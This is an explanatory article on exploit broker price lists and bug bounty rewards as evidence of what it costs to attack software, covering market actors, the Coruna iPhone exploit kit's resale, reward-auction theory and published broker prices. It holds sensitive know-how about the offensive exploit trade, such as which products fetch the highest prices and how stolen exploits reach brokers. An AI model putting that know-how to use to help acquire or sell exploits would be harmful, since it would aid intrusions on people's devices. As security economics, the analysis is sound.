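# Exploit broker and bug bounty prices as measures of attacker cost

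## What is bought and sold, and what attacker cost means

Exploit prices are what governments, brokers, software makers and criminals pay for knowledge of software flaws. Most of the trade is private, but a few brokers advertise what they will pay, many software makers publish their rewards, and court cases and leaked emails have exposed some actual deals. People judging the security of a phone, browser or server sometimes use these prices as evidence of attacker cost, meaning what someone would have to spend to break in.

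### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain access or control.

As a comparison, suppose the electronic locks on a hotel's doors have a design fault. The fault is the vulnerability, and a gadget that uses it to open the doors is the exploit. While the lock's maker does not know about the fault, it is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. People also use the word for the exploit. Once the maker has announced the fault and shipped new parts, it becomes an n-day, and the gadget still opens any door whose owner has not fitted them. A thief who wants what is in a guest's safe needs one gadget for the lift, another for the room and another for the safe. Together these form an exploit chain, a set of exploits that achieves a result none of them could achieve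 alone.

On a phone, a chain might begin with code that runs when the owner opens a web page and end with full control of the device. In the trade, running one's own code on a machine over a network is called remote code execution, and moving from limited to full rights on a machine already entered is called privilege escalation. In data centres there is also the hypervisor escape, which breaks out of a virtual machine into the physical host that runs it.

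Attackers use zero-days less often than simpler means such as n-days, which exploit flaws that are already public. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compares a zero-day exploit to an F-35 fighter jet and an n-day to a commercial drone, which is cheap, plentiful and also able to deliver a payload. N-days work against phones too. *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) describes a November 2026 campaign in which a Russian group used them to attack iPhones and Android devices, mainly in Ukraine.

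### A report, an exploit and a maintained chain

Someone who has just found a flaw can report it but does not yet have a working exploit. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the finder must still work out whether the flaw lets an attacker do anything useful, whether code can use it reliably or might alert the target, and whether that code works on more than one version of the product. A buyer who fears detection will also want testing, during which the maker may find and fix the flaw. Even a reliable exploit is often not enough by itself. DeSombre Bernsen writes that by 2025 an attacker often needed a full chain of exploits to achieve anything against a modern business system, and not all exploits fit into the same chain.

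*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) treats bug reports and exploit chains as different products with different buyers and prices, even where they concern the same defect. A software maker needs a report with enough evidence to reproduce the defect and judge how serious it is. The buyer of a chain wants it to work undetected on a real target running current software versions.

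Keeping a chain working takes further work because the maker keeps changing the product. Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits that Google's analysts recovered in 2025, contained 23 exploits in five full chains and covered iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). The developers had written five exploits for the first step alone, inside the browser, each for a different range of iOS versions. A customer who had bought only the earliest of these would have lost access as soon as the target installed iOS 15.2.

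Sellers charge for this upkeep separately. The contracts of one seller, Peter Williams, are on record because he was prosecuted for stealing what he sold while he was a manager at a US defence contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, the contracts required payment at the initial sale and further periodic payments for follow-on support.

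### Buyers and sellers

Google's *Buying Spying* divides the offensive trade into four groups: researchers who find flaws and write exploits, brokers and other suppliers, spyware firms, and government customers. Criminals and software makers also pay for the researchers' work.

The finders include large defence contractors, small specialist firms and people working alone. Many people are interested in the work, and HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for software makers, reported around 600,000 users in 2020. Far fewer can supply a government. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write the exploit for it, and that only the low hundreds could learn to do it well.

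Governments buy exploits to spy, to support military operations and to investigate crimes. They pay for secrecy, since a maker that learns of the flaw will fix it, and often for exclusive use as well. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that some US customers would not let them sell the same exploit to another US agency, and that others bought a firm's whole catalogue to hide which item they wanted. One agency may have staff who can build the rest of a system around a single exploit, while another needs a finished system with support. Buying an exploit does not guarantee that it stays secret, because a US agency that buys an individual exploit must normally submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to tell the maker. Exclusivity is close to impossible to check. The buyer has only the seller's word that nobody else has the same exploit, and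 a second researcher may find the flaw independently, which the trade calls a collision.

An exploit broker buys exploits from finders and sells them, mostly to governments and their suppliers. Brokers exist largely because finders and buyers have trouble meeting. A researcher who has never worked for a government rarely knows whom to call, and the agencies do not advertise. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who usually pass on a single component, from resellers, who repackage a complete intrusion product and add training or technical help. Either can be a company or one person with the right contacts.

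Spyware firms such as NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, and Intellexa, the company behind Predator, buy exploits and combine them with software that collects a victim's data. They sell the complete product to customers that include governments without the skill to build their own. Spyware firms now account for a large share of known zero-day use. Decipher's *Google* (2026) reports that Google attributed 18 of the zero-days it tracked in 2025 to spyware firms and 15 to state espionage groups, the first time the firms' total was higher. These counts include only attacks that somebody detected and could attribute, so they would miss the most careful users.

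Criminals want money from many victims, so an exploit can be useful to them even if others have it. An n-day can work if enough people are slow to update.

A bug bounty is a reward that a product's maker, or someone acting for it, pays for reporting a vulnerability so that the maker can fix it. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, the maker pays for disclosure and for evidence good enough to act on. It does not need stealth or exclusive access to its customers' devices. The sale is legal, and the finder usually gets public credit. Once the maker releases a fix, an exploit for that flaw works only on devices that have not installed the fix.

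### The path of one exploit

Coruna's developers gave each exploit in the kit a code name. The history of one, "cassowary", is unusually well documented. It targeted the iPhone's browser engine and worked on the newest versions of iOS that the kit could attack.

Coruna's origin is known only from press reports. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the US contractor L3Harris said that the company's hacking and surveillance division, Trenchant, had developed Coruna at least in part. Somebody had used the flaw behind cassowary as a zero-day before Apple fixed it on January 22, 2024, which made it an n-day.

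Attackers kept using the exploit after that. In February 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group caught a customer of a surveillance company sending it to an iPhone that still ran the older software. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used hacked Ukrainian websites to deliver the same code to selected visitors. At the end of the year Google's analysts found it on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. The group behind those sites wanted money, and the program it installed searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets.

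Google's analysts could not establish how the kit passed between users, but they took its movement as a sign of an active second-hand market. The Williams case is a documented example of such a transfer. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from April 2022 to August 2025 Williams took at least eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports the US Treasury's account of the next step, in which the broker Operation Zero acquired at least eight stolen tools made for those same customers and sold them to at least one unauthorised user.

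Legal sales can also pass through several intermediaries. Roberts and colleagues found that when Bangladesh acquired surveillance technology from the Intellexa group in 2021, an Intellexa reseller had first sold it to a broker, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. Each intermediary tends to add a mark-up and makes it harder for the final buyer to learn who wrote the code or who else has it.

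### Work factor and the four quantities

Security engineers use the term "work factor" for the effort an attacker needs to defeat a protection. They can state it in money, time or skill, and for some protections they have a number. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes a skilled person with specified tools needs to get in. Guessing a 128-bit encryption key takes about 2^127 attempts on average. Operating systems and browsers have no comparable rating, because their resistance depends on flaws that nobody has found yet or that their finders have kept secret.

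A company that guards valuable AI models has good reason to want such a number. A trained model is a file of numerical values, called weights, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to train it. Mostly ordinary software, such as operating systems, hypervisors and the browsers on employees' laptops, stands between a thief and the file. The company has to decide how much protection is enough against the thieves it expects, who may be anything from amateurs to state intelligence services (the research organisation RAND sorts them into five tiers). A figure in money would let it compare the resistance of each layer with a thief's likely budget and with the model's value. Audits and counts of past flaws do not produce such a figure. The company needs to know the cost to break, which is the least that any capable party must spend to find and exploit a vulnerability in the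 system. No broker quotes that directly, but a broker's price list appeals to a company with no other measure because it gives a dollar amount for a named product and comes from a firm that says it will pay.

Part of the difficulty is that "what an exploit costs" can refer to four different amounts.

Production cost is what the maker of an exploit spends on labour, computing and failed attempts. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that an exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time labour. Failed attempts count because a team that abandons two projects before finishing a third has to recover the cost of all three.

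The purchase price is what a buyer pays a seller. Production cost limits supply, because few people will keep making exploits at a loss, but it does not fix the price. Pesoli and colleagues write the price of any product in this trade as

P = f(U, S, X, R, A)

where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X exclusivity and operational constraints, R legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. They leave the function f unspecified, so the formula is a list of influences and cannot predict a price. It does make clear how many things can move a price while the work of making the exploit stays the same. Theft separates the two amounts completely. Williams had not paid to develop the components he sold, and his price is no guide to what his employer had spent on them.

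An exploit's value to a buyer is the most the buyer would sensibly pay for it, which depends on the buyer's purpose. An intelligence service may badly want to get into one official's phone and have no other way to do it, while a thief will value the same exploit by the money in the wallets it gives access to. Neither has to reveal this maximum to buy the exploit, and a buyer who pays less keeps the difference.

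The full cost of an operation includes everything the attacker needs besides the exploit. DeSombre Bernsen counts two other kinds of custom software that operations often use: the malware that runs on the target and the system that controls it remotely. The attacker also needs staff, servers and a way to reach the victim. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) describe an operation that spread iPhone exploits through online advertisements. Its operators had not written the exploit kits, which came from Coruna and a similar family called DarkSword, but they bought advertising on a large scale and used more than 480 domains between May and November 2026, with targets in over 47 countries. Other attackers have no exploit to pay for. In Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, intruders first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing login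 credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%.

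## What a price can prove about the cost of an attack

Outsiders rarely see what it costs to make an exploit. They see bounty rewards, a few sales and a larger number of advertised offers, and have to infer the cost from these. How much they can infer depends on the kind of price.

### A reward that rises until someone claims it

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed using rewards to measure security. He argued that software makers neglected security because customers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one and so would not pay more for it. He wanted to give customers a dollar figure for the cost to break a product, as cryptographers already did for ciphers. Cryptographers calculate what an adversary would spend to break a cipher with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods, and compare that with the value of what the cipher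 protects. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, as long as the thief cannot spread that cost over ten or more thefts.

Nobody can do this calculation for an operating system, so Schechter suggested letting people try to break it. The maker offers a reward for every new vulnerability and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would profit by doing so, so if nobody does, the maker can claim that the cost to break is at least as high as the reward. The maker can also offer a smaller reward for an exploit against a competitor's product. If somebody delivers one, the competitor's cost to break is no higher than that smaller reward. A trusted third party must confirm the purchase and keep the details from the competitor, who would otherwise get a free security fix.

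A fixed reward is wasteful because the maker pays the full amount even for flaws that someone would have reported for much less. Schechter therefore proposed starting the reward low and raising it over time. Suppose finding a flaw costs one tester $400 and another $700. The first would like to wait for a reward of several thousand dollars, but the second can profitably claim it once it passes $700, so the first has to claim it somewhere between $400 and $700. The reward paid therefore lies between the lowest and second-lowest costs. It is a good estimate of the lowest cost if many testers are about equally skilled, but a poor one if a single tester is far better than the rest.

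### Ozment's auction

*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) recognised this scheme as a reverse Dutch auction. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. Here the software maker is the only buyer, and the price rises until one of many possible sellers accepts. After each claim, the price returns to its starting level. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour, so it reaches $436 after fourteen days without a report. The maker then releases the product, restarts the reward at $250 and advertises that figure as a "security assurance".

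Ozment used auction theory to find weaknesses in the plan. Testers are the sellers in this auction, and they have to spend money before they can bid. They must learn the product and search it, and they get nothing if the search fails or someone else reports the flaw first. If that keeps most capable people away, the price is weak evidence about the product. Ozment suggested setting the first rewards high and giving finders public credit. Ozment also suggested that the maker commit to a minimum total payout or a minimum duration, with the money in escrow, so that testers could expect to recover the effort of learning the product over several finds.

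Testers can also cheat. A tester might report a flaw and then sell it to criminals who will use it before the fix is ready. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if attacks appeared before the fix, but this deters only testers whose buyers would pay less than the amount withheld. He accepted that the problem had no complete solution. Testers might also agree to hold back reports until the reward had climbed. Ozment therefore wanted to keep the number of testers secret, so that no group could be sure it included all of them. He also wanted to offer testers a small benefit for registering with the third party, which would let the maker adjust the reward to the number taking part. An engineer at the company might also plant flaws for a friend to report.

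The maker might also be tempted to ask someone to report a flaw it already knew about, to reset a reward that had become embarrassingly large. Ozment thought concern for its reputation would usually prevent this.

He considered other problems fundamental. The first was expense, because a maker that advertises a level of security has to pay that amount for every flaw anyone reports. He estimated the budget as

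B = rt + vR₀

where r is the rate at which the reward rises, t the length of the programme, v the number of vulnerabilities reported and R₀ the starting reward. With a $250 starting reward that rises by $1 an hour, a year in which people report 20 flaws costs at most $8,760 + $5,000 = $13,760. A maker that wanted to advertise a floor of $1 million would pay more than $20 million for the same 20 flaws. Frequent fixes might also make the product look insecure, and people who used to report flaws for nothing would now expect money. Finally, the maker would have to give testers copies of the product, which some would take just to avoid buying it.

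In his 2007 dissertation, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment considered paying testers for negative results, such as a report that someone had run the software for ten thousand hours without a failure. He rejected the idea because the software's maker could not check the claim, and someone who had done no work could always underbid someone who had. An unclaimed reward has a similar defect, since nobody knows how much work people put into trying to claim it.

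The proposal also attracted interest in the US military. Panton (2013), in *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market*, recommended that the Defense Department run such a market during a system's development and include the cost to break the system among its measures.

### Counting failed attempts

Ozment's point about entry costs also affects what an exploit costs to make. Suppose that each attempt to produce one costs $100,000 and that one attempt in four succeeds. On average it takes four attempts to get one exploit, so

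average cost per exploit = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success = $100,000 ÷ 0.25 = $400,000.

Actual spending will vary widely around that average. A quarter of teams succeed on the first attempt and spend $100,000. About a third (0.75⁴, or 32%) fail four times in a row and have to spend more than $400,000. A team that wants a 95% chance of at least one exploit needs enough money for eleven attempts, or $1.1 million.

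Anyone who hears only about the successful attempt will put the cost at $100,000, a quarter of the true average. Pesoli and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. The run that found a widely reported flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole campaign of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

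### What a claimed reward shows

When someone claims a reward, the obvious inference is that finding the flaw cost them no more than the reward. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reported such claims from a contest in which researchers demonstrate exploits for prizes. The entrants presumably expected to win more than they spent.

Finders have already spent their money by the time they claim a reward, so the reward may be less than the actual cost. A team that spent $600,000 hoping for a larger sale will still accept $200,000 if no better offer arrives. Some people work at a loss for their reputation. Ozment noted that an ordinary user may also find a flaw by accident, with no search costs. A claimed reward therefore caps the finder's expected cost only if the finder was working for money and judged the odds sensibly. The cap also applies only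 to what the finder handed over, which may be a report or a single demonstration rather than an exploit that someone will maintain for years.

Schechter also assumed that if a tester will sell an exploit to a software company at a certain price, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount. Many researchers would refuse to sell to criminals, so this assumption is too strong. His upper bound on the cost to break holds without it, because that cost is the least that any capable party must spend, and the finder is a capable party. But a criminal gang that has nobody with the finder's skill and no way to hire such a person could face a far higher cost.

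### When an unclaimed reward gives a floor

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was sceptical of unclaimed rewards well before Schechter's proposal. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), he imagined offering $10,000 to the first person who broke into his house and stole a book. If nobody did, competent burglars might not have heard of the offer, or they might all have been busy. One burglar might have found it easier to forge the title to the house. Another might have broken in, looked around and decided to come back when the house held something worth more than $10,000.

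An unclaimed reward gives a lower bound on the cost of an attack only if capable people knew about the reward, were free to claim it, had no better buyer and thought it worth trying. Schneier calculated that at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent analyst's time, which is too little even to read through the code. At the same rate, $1 million pays for about four years, but the analyst may find nothing or lose to someone faster.

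Suppose an attempt to develop an exploit costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in four, so an exploit costs $400,000 on average. If a rival claims the prize first in half of cases, an attempt has a one-in-eight chance of winning it and breaks even only if the prize is $800,000. A $700,000 prize could therefore go unclaimed indefinitely. Someone who treated that prize as a lower bound on the exploit's cost would put the cost at $700,000 or more, which is at least 75% too high.

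The rules can also keep capable people from claiming the prize. In the mid-1980s the designers of the FEAL cipher published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Nobody won, although cryptographers later broke FEAL by several methods and, according to Schneier, everyone agrees that it was badly flawed. The contest had given entrants much less to work with than cryptographers normally assume an attacker has. Errata Security (2013) similarly criticized companies that limit a challenge to the part of their system they know is secure, since a real attacker would go after the weakest part.

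Google's Project Zero Prize failed to meet several of the conditions. In September 2016 Google offered up to $200,000 for a way to take over an Android phone remotely without any action by its owner. The contest closed about six months later without a valid entry. Silvanovich (2017), a member of the Google team that ran it, wrote that flaws of the required kind were rare and that the time or the money may have been inadequate. She did not conclude that Android was secure. Some participants had found flaws but saved them for contests with smaller prizes and easier rules. TechCentral.ie quoted people who had responded to the announcement by pointing out that other buyers would pay much more.

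A prize for WhatsApp exploits later rose much as Schechter had envisaged. According to SecurityWeek (2025), the Pwn2Own contest in Ireland offered up to $300,000 in 2024 for an exploit that required no action by the user, and nobody demonstrated one. In 2025 the organisers raised the prize to $1 million. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025) recorded that a team entered but withdrew, and the prize again went unclaimed. A broker had already advertised at least $3 million for WhatsApp exploits, so anyone who had one and was willing to sell to a broker had a reason to stay away from the contest. The unclaimed prize therefore does not show that such an exploit costs at least $1 million.

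Even a sound floor on the cost of an attack can disappear quickly. Ozment warned in 2007 that a new tool or a new type of vulnerability could rapidly make an estimate of this kind obsolete. In 2023 Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for solving a cryptographic puzzle that involved no software flaw. The puzzle was the origin of certain "seed" numbers behind widely used US cryptographic standards. A government cryptographer was rumoured to have produced them by scrambling English sentences, and the reward was for working out those sentences. A team from Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026, according to Valsorda's *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) credits the company's Claude model with the solution. The seeds had come from an ordinary random number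 generator started from the computer's clock, so anyone trying to guess sentences had been working on the wrong problem.

### Sales and advertised offers

A completed sale shows that the buyer, and anyone else the seller would accept, could get the exploit for no more than the sale price. But the prices that Peter Williams's employer charged its approved customers would not have shown how much the Russian broker needed to spend, because the firm would not have sold to the broker.

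A sale price does not set an upper limit on production cost, because the seller may have other customers for the same code. Suppose a firm spends $400,000 on an exploit and sells it to eight agencies for $80,000 each, earning $640,000. An outsider who knew of only one sale and assumed it covered the firm's costs would estimate them at no more than $80,000, a fifth of the real figure. A sale price does not set a lower limit either, because another seller might have charged less.

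An advertised offer alone sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on the cost of an attack. If a broker advertises $5 million for an exploit, it may cost $50,000 to make, or nobody may be able to make it. The broker may lack the money, or may be advertising mainly to get researchers' attention. Pesoli and colleagues likewise treat public broker prices as evidence only of what buyers advertise that they will pay. An analyst needs evidence that somebody accepted the offer to infer an upper bound. Inferring a lower bound requires knowing that nobody accepted it and that all the other conditions for an unclaimed reward held. Brokers seldom publish whether anyone accepted an offer.

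Offers can still give reason to doubt other evidence. The advertised price for WhatsApp exploits could not show what one cost, but it was enough to cast doubt on the minimum cost implied by the contest prize.

### How the same exploit can have several prices

Suppose an exploit is worth $5 million to an intelligence agency and costs $400,000 to make, and only one firm can supply it. The firm will not start work for less than $400,000, and the agency will not pay more than $5 million. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have $4.6 million to divide. An even split gives a price of $2.7 million. A firm that knows how badly the agency needs the exploit may get close to $5 million. An agency that can wait may pay much less, particularly if the firm has already done the work and fears the product's maker will fix the flaw.

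Now suppose a second firm can make an equivalent exploit for $600,000 and a third for $900,000. The second firm would undercut any price much above $600,000, so the price falls from $2.7 million to just under $600,000, even though the agency's need and the first firm's costs haven't changed. If many firms could do the work for $400,000, competition would push the price down to about that.

| Who can supply the exploit | Likely price | Price compared with the lowest production cost |
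|---|---|---|
| One firm, at $400,000 | Between $400,000 and $5 million | 1 to 12.5 times |
| Three firms, at $400,000, $600,000 and $900,000 | Just under $600,000 | About 1.5 times |
| Many firms, at $400,000 | About $400,000 | About the same |

The price is a good measure of production cost only when there are many equally capable suppliers. An outsider who knows only the price cannot tell how many suppliers there were.

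The price function of Pesoli and colleagues, P = f(U, S, X, R, A), includes the number of suppliers under scarcity (S). If a product update breaks the second and third firms' exploits, the first firm becomes the only supplier and can ask for millions, though it has done no extra work. Usefulness to the buyer (U) can change just as suddenly, for example when a war makes one official's phone much more important. If the agency demands exclusive use (X), the firm will want compensation for lost sales to other customers. New sanctions increase the legal risk (R), and a seller who might go to prison will ask for more.

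A, the available substitutes, limits what a sensible buyer will pay. Attackers trying to compromise a company's software can steal credentials, recruit an insider or, in one of Pesoli and colleagues' examples, set up a fake company. If the agency can get the same information by bribing an employee for $1 million, the exploit is worth no more than about $1 million to it. If the company then tightens its controls so that no single employee can help, the limit returns to $5 million. The company has become harder to attack, but the exploit still costs $400,000 to make.

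A large buyer could raise prices deliberately. Denning (2015) discusses a proposal by the security researcher Dan Geer for the US government to buy all vulnerabilities, offering perhaps ten times as much as any competitor, and share them with software makers and the public. Prices would immediately jump tenfold, but finding a flaw would take as much labour as before. Geer expected the money to attract more finders, who might eventually find and expose most flaws if flaws are fairly scarce.

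Prices also rise when the work becomes harder, and people in the trade have explained past increases this way. The price function allows for this, since harder work means fewer suppliers. But a rising price alone cannot show that production cost has gone up, and a company that took it as proof of better security could be mistaken.

### Attackers who do not pay the market price

A state with its own researchers does not need to buy exploits. If its staff can make the $400,000 exploit, the state pays their salaries and computing bills and gives up whatever else they would have produced in that time. The value of the best alternative it gives up is the opportunity cost, which may be small if the team had little else to do, or large if the work delays an exploit against a more important target. The $2.7 million that another agency pays on the market is relevant only if the state would otherwise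 buy or sell there.

For a state that already has a stockpile, the money spent on making or buying the exploits is gone whether it uses them or not. The cost of using one is the risk of losing it, because a victim may notice the attack and the product's maker may then fix the flaw. Suppose the agency puts that risk at 5% for one operation, and a replacement would cost $2.7 million. The expected loss is

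0.05 × $2,700,000 = $135,000

or one-twentieth of the market price. It would be lower still if the agency had a second exploit that did the same job, and close to zero if the maker was about to remove the vulnerable component anyway.

The opportunity cost can also be higher than the market price. An agency may have only one exploit for a system it expects to need access to in a war. If it could buy a replacement immediately, it would lose no more than the replacement's price. If nobody is selling one, the agency may refuse to risk the exploit on a lesser target, even one that would have justified spending $2.7 million.

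Rewards reveal little about these attackers. Ozment recognised that the maker would never hear of a flaw if its finder preferred to exploit it or could sell it on the black market for more than the reward. An agency that keeps flaws for its own operations is an example of the first case. A $1 million reward can therefore go unclaimed for years while an agency has a working exploit that it would risk on an operation worth a fraction of that sum.

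## Reading and comparing broker price lists

A few brokers have published what they will pay researchers for exploits. Their lists cover dozens of products, far more than documented sales do, so people who want to know the dollar cost of attacking a particular browser or server often start with them. An advertised offer alone cannot set a bound on that cost, but differences between offers might still be informative, for example when a broker offers fifty times as much for an iPhone exploit as for a firewall exploit.

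### The lists since 2015

Zerodium, which the security researcher Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015, was the first broker to publish a full price chart. In September 2015 it offered $1 million for a way to take remote control of the latest iPhones and iPads, which was the largest prize on record for this kind of exploit, according to Fortune (2015). A year later Zerodium tripled its payment for an iPhone or iPad exploit to $1.5 million, as Reisinger reported in *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad* (2016). The regular price before that increase must have been about $500,000, so anyone who treated the 2015 prize as the regular price would have overestimated it by a factor of two.

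In September 2019, Zerodium began to offer more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits, with maximum prices of $2.5 million and $2 million. Paganini (2019), in *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*, also mentions that in March of that year Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for exploits against two hypervisors, VMware ESXi and Microsoft Hyper-V. Zerodium had never offered to buy Hyper-V exploits before.

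Zerodium's highest public price was still $2.5 million in 2023. In January 2025 the firm replaced its website with a single page containing an encryption key, according to the privacy wiki PrivacyTools. ForkLog's *The zero-day market* attributes Zerodium's decline to richer competitors and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the useful life of the exploits brokers bought.

Crowdfense, a competing broker in the United Arab Emirates, introduced itself to reporters in 2018 with a press release offering up to $3 million for iPhone and Android exploits. Vice's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone* called this the highest public price for such tools. Crowdfense kept the same maximum in 2019. In 2024 it announced a new programme worth $30 million in total. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* gives the new prices as $5 million to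 $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits. ForkLog found the same maximums on offer in May 2026.

The Russian broker Operation Zero made a much larger jump in 2023, raising its offer for a full iPhone or Android chain from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. It specified that the end user would be a country outside NATO. The United States sanctioned the firm on February 24, 2026, so Americans can no longer legally sell to it at any price. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, describes the sanctions as the first enforcement action under a US law against the theft of intellectual property.

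In 2025 a new firm, Advanced Security Solutions, also offered $20 million, for tools that could break into any smartphone. The firm did not disclose who was behind it, and an anonymous researcher in TechCrunch's *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* said they would not deal with it for that reason.

China once had open buying programmes too. One, the Nvwa Project, sought exploits on social media in April 2020 and promised a "very generous bonus". Its website has since gone, and TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* explains that changes in Chinese regulation have pushed most such programmes out of public view. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, compiled the public price lists as of early 2026. Of the detailed lists it included, only Crowdfense's was still in use.

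### What an entry covers

The table gives the main entries from TrendAI's compilation, with Zerodium's last known prices for comparison. A zero-click exploit works without any action by the victim, while a one-click exploit requires one, such as opening a link. A full chain contains every exploit needed for the stated result. For a browser, this usually means one exploit to run code inside the browser, one to escape the sandbox (the restricted compartment in which the browser handles web pages) and one to gain full rights on the device.

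| Platform | Exploit | Crowdfense, early 2026 | Zerodium, last known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | iPhone, zero-click full chain | $5–7 million | $2 million |
| | Android, zero-click full chain | $5 million | $2.5 million, with persistence |
| Browsers on phones | Safari, one-click full chain | $2.5–3.5 million | – |
| | Chrome, one-click full chain | $2–3 million | – |
| Browsers on computers | Chrome, full chain | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
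| | Firefox, full chain | $300,000 | – |
| Desktop systems | Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million |
| | Windows or Linux, privilege escalation only | $100,000 | – |
| Server software | Apache or Microsoft IIS, remote code execution | $500,000 | $200,000–500,000 |
| | Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint, remote code execution | $250,000 | – |
| Hypervisors | VMware ESXi or Hyper-V, escape to the host | $500,000 | $500,000 (March 2019 offer) |
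| Firewalls and VPN appliances | Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix, SonicWall or Sophos, remote code execution | $100,000 | – |
| | Juniper, remote code execution | $75,000 | – |

Some of these amounts are for a complete attack and others for one component. A $100,000 Windows privilege escalation exploit is useless to an attacker who has no way onto the machine, while the $1.5 million Chrome entry is for the whole route from a web page to control of the computer. The difference between the two amounts is therefore almost no evidence of whether Google or Microsoft writes safer code.

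Brokers also pay much more for exploits that need no user interaction. Crowdfense pays $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone chain that needs no click, twice the $2.5 million to $3.5 million it pays for one that starts in Safari and needs a click. In its 2019 list, Zerodium offered up to $1.5 million for a WhatsApp exploit that needed no click and up to $1 million for one that did.

Persistence means that the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, explains that this is harder to achieve because software normally needs the user's consent or elevated rights to install itself permanently. Zerodium required persistence for its highest phone prices in 2019. Crowdfense's entries, as TrendAI reproduces them, do not mention it. Zerodium's price of $2 million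 for an iPhone chain and Crowdfense's price of up to $7 million may therefore be for slightly different products. If Crowdfense does not require persistence, the price of an identical chain has risen by more than the table suggests.

The table does not show whether prices are for exclusive rights. Pavlovskaia and Belousov (2024) write in *Dark Deals* that Zerodium typically bought exclusive rights, so its prices should include compensation for the later sales a researcher gave up.

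Brokers also promise less than the headline amounts suggest, because most are maximums. Paganini quotes Zerodium as saying it paid between $2,000 and $2 million per submission. The amount depended on the product's popularity and security, whether the exploit chain was complete, how reliably it worked and which versions it covered. Even a perfect submission did not guarantee payment, because the terms of the 2015 prize, which Fortune quotes, allowed Zerodium to make no offer "for any/no reason".

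A fair comparison therefore needs two entries from the same broker and the same date, for exploits that do the same thing and require the same amount of action from the victim. Exchange at $250,000 and Apache at $500,000 nearly meet this standard, since both entries are for remote code execution on a server. So do Chrome and Firefox on the desktop, where Chrome's price is five times Firefox's. Firefox may be easier to break, or fewer of the people governments want to spy on may use it.

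### Android overtakes the iPhone

Until September 2019, Zerodium offered more for iPhone exploits than for Android exploits, which fit many people's assumption that the iPhone was harder to break into. Zerodium then began offering more for Android exploits, but this did not necessarily mean that Android had become the more secure system.

Accounts of what changed differ slightly. CERT-EU reported that the price of an iPhone chain had fallen by $500,000, to $2 million. Zerodium mentioned a cut only for one-click iPhone exploits in its announcement, which Paganini reproduced. CERT-EU's figures imply an earlier price of $2.5 million, above the $2 million maximum that Zerodium stated on its site. Probably the zero-click iPhone price stayed the same, the Android price rose above it, and the one-click iPhone price fell.

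Bekrar gave two reasons. He said that the large number of available iPhone exploits was driving down the price of new ones, and that Google's and Samsung's security teams had made full Android chains "very hard and time consuming" to develop.

The first of these reasons fits the cut in the one-click price well. A broker that already has several working iPhone exploits has little use for another, and Bekrar could see what researchers were sending him. But a glut need not mean that iPhones had become easier to attack. Zerodium had offered a $1 million iPhone prize in 2015 and raised its regular iPhone price to $1.5 million in 2016, and before September 2019 it had never offered more for Android than for iPhone exploits. Researchers who wanted the money had good reason to learn how iPhones work. Four years of this could have produced a surplus of iPhone exploits and a shortage of Android ones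 even if the two systems were equally hard to break.

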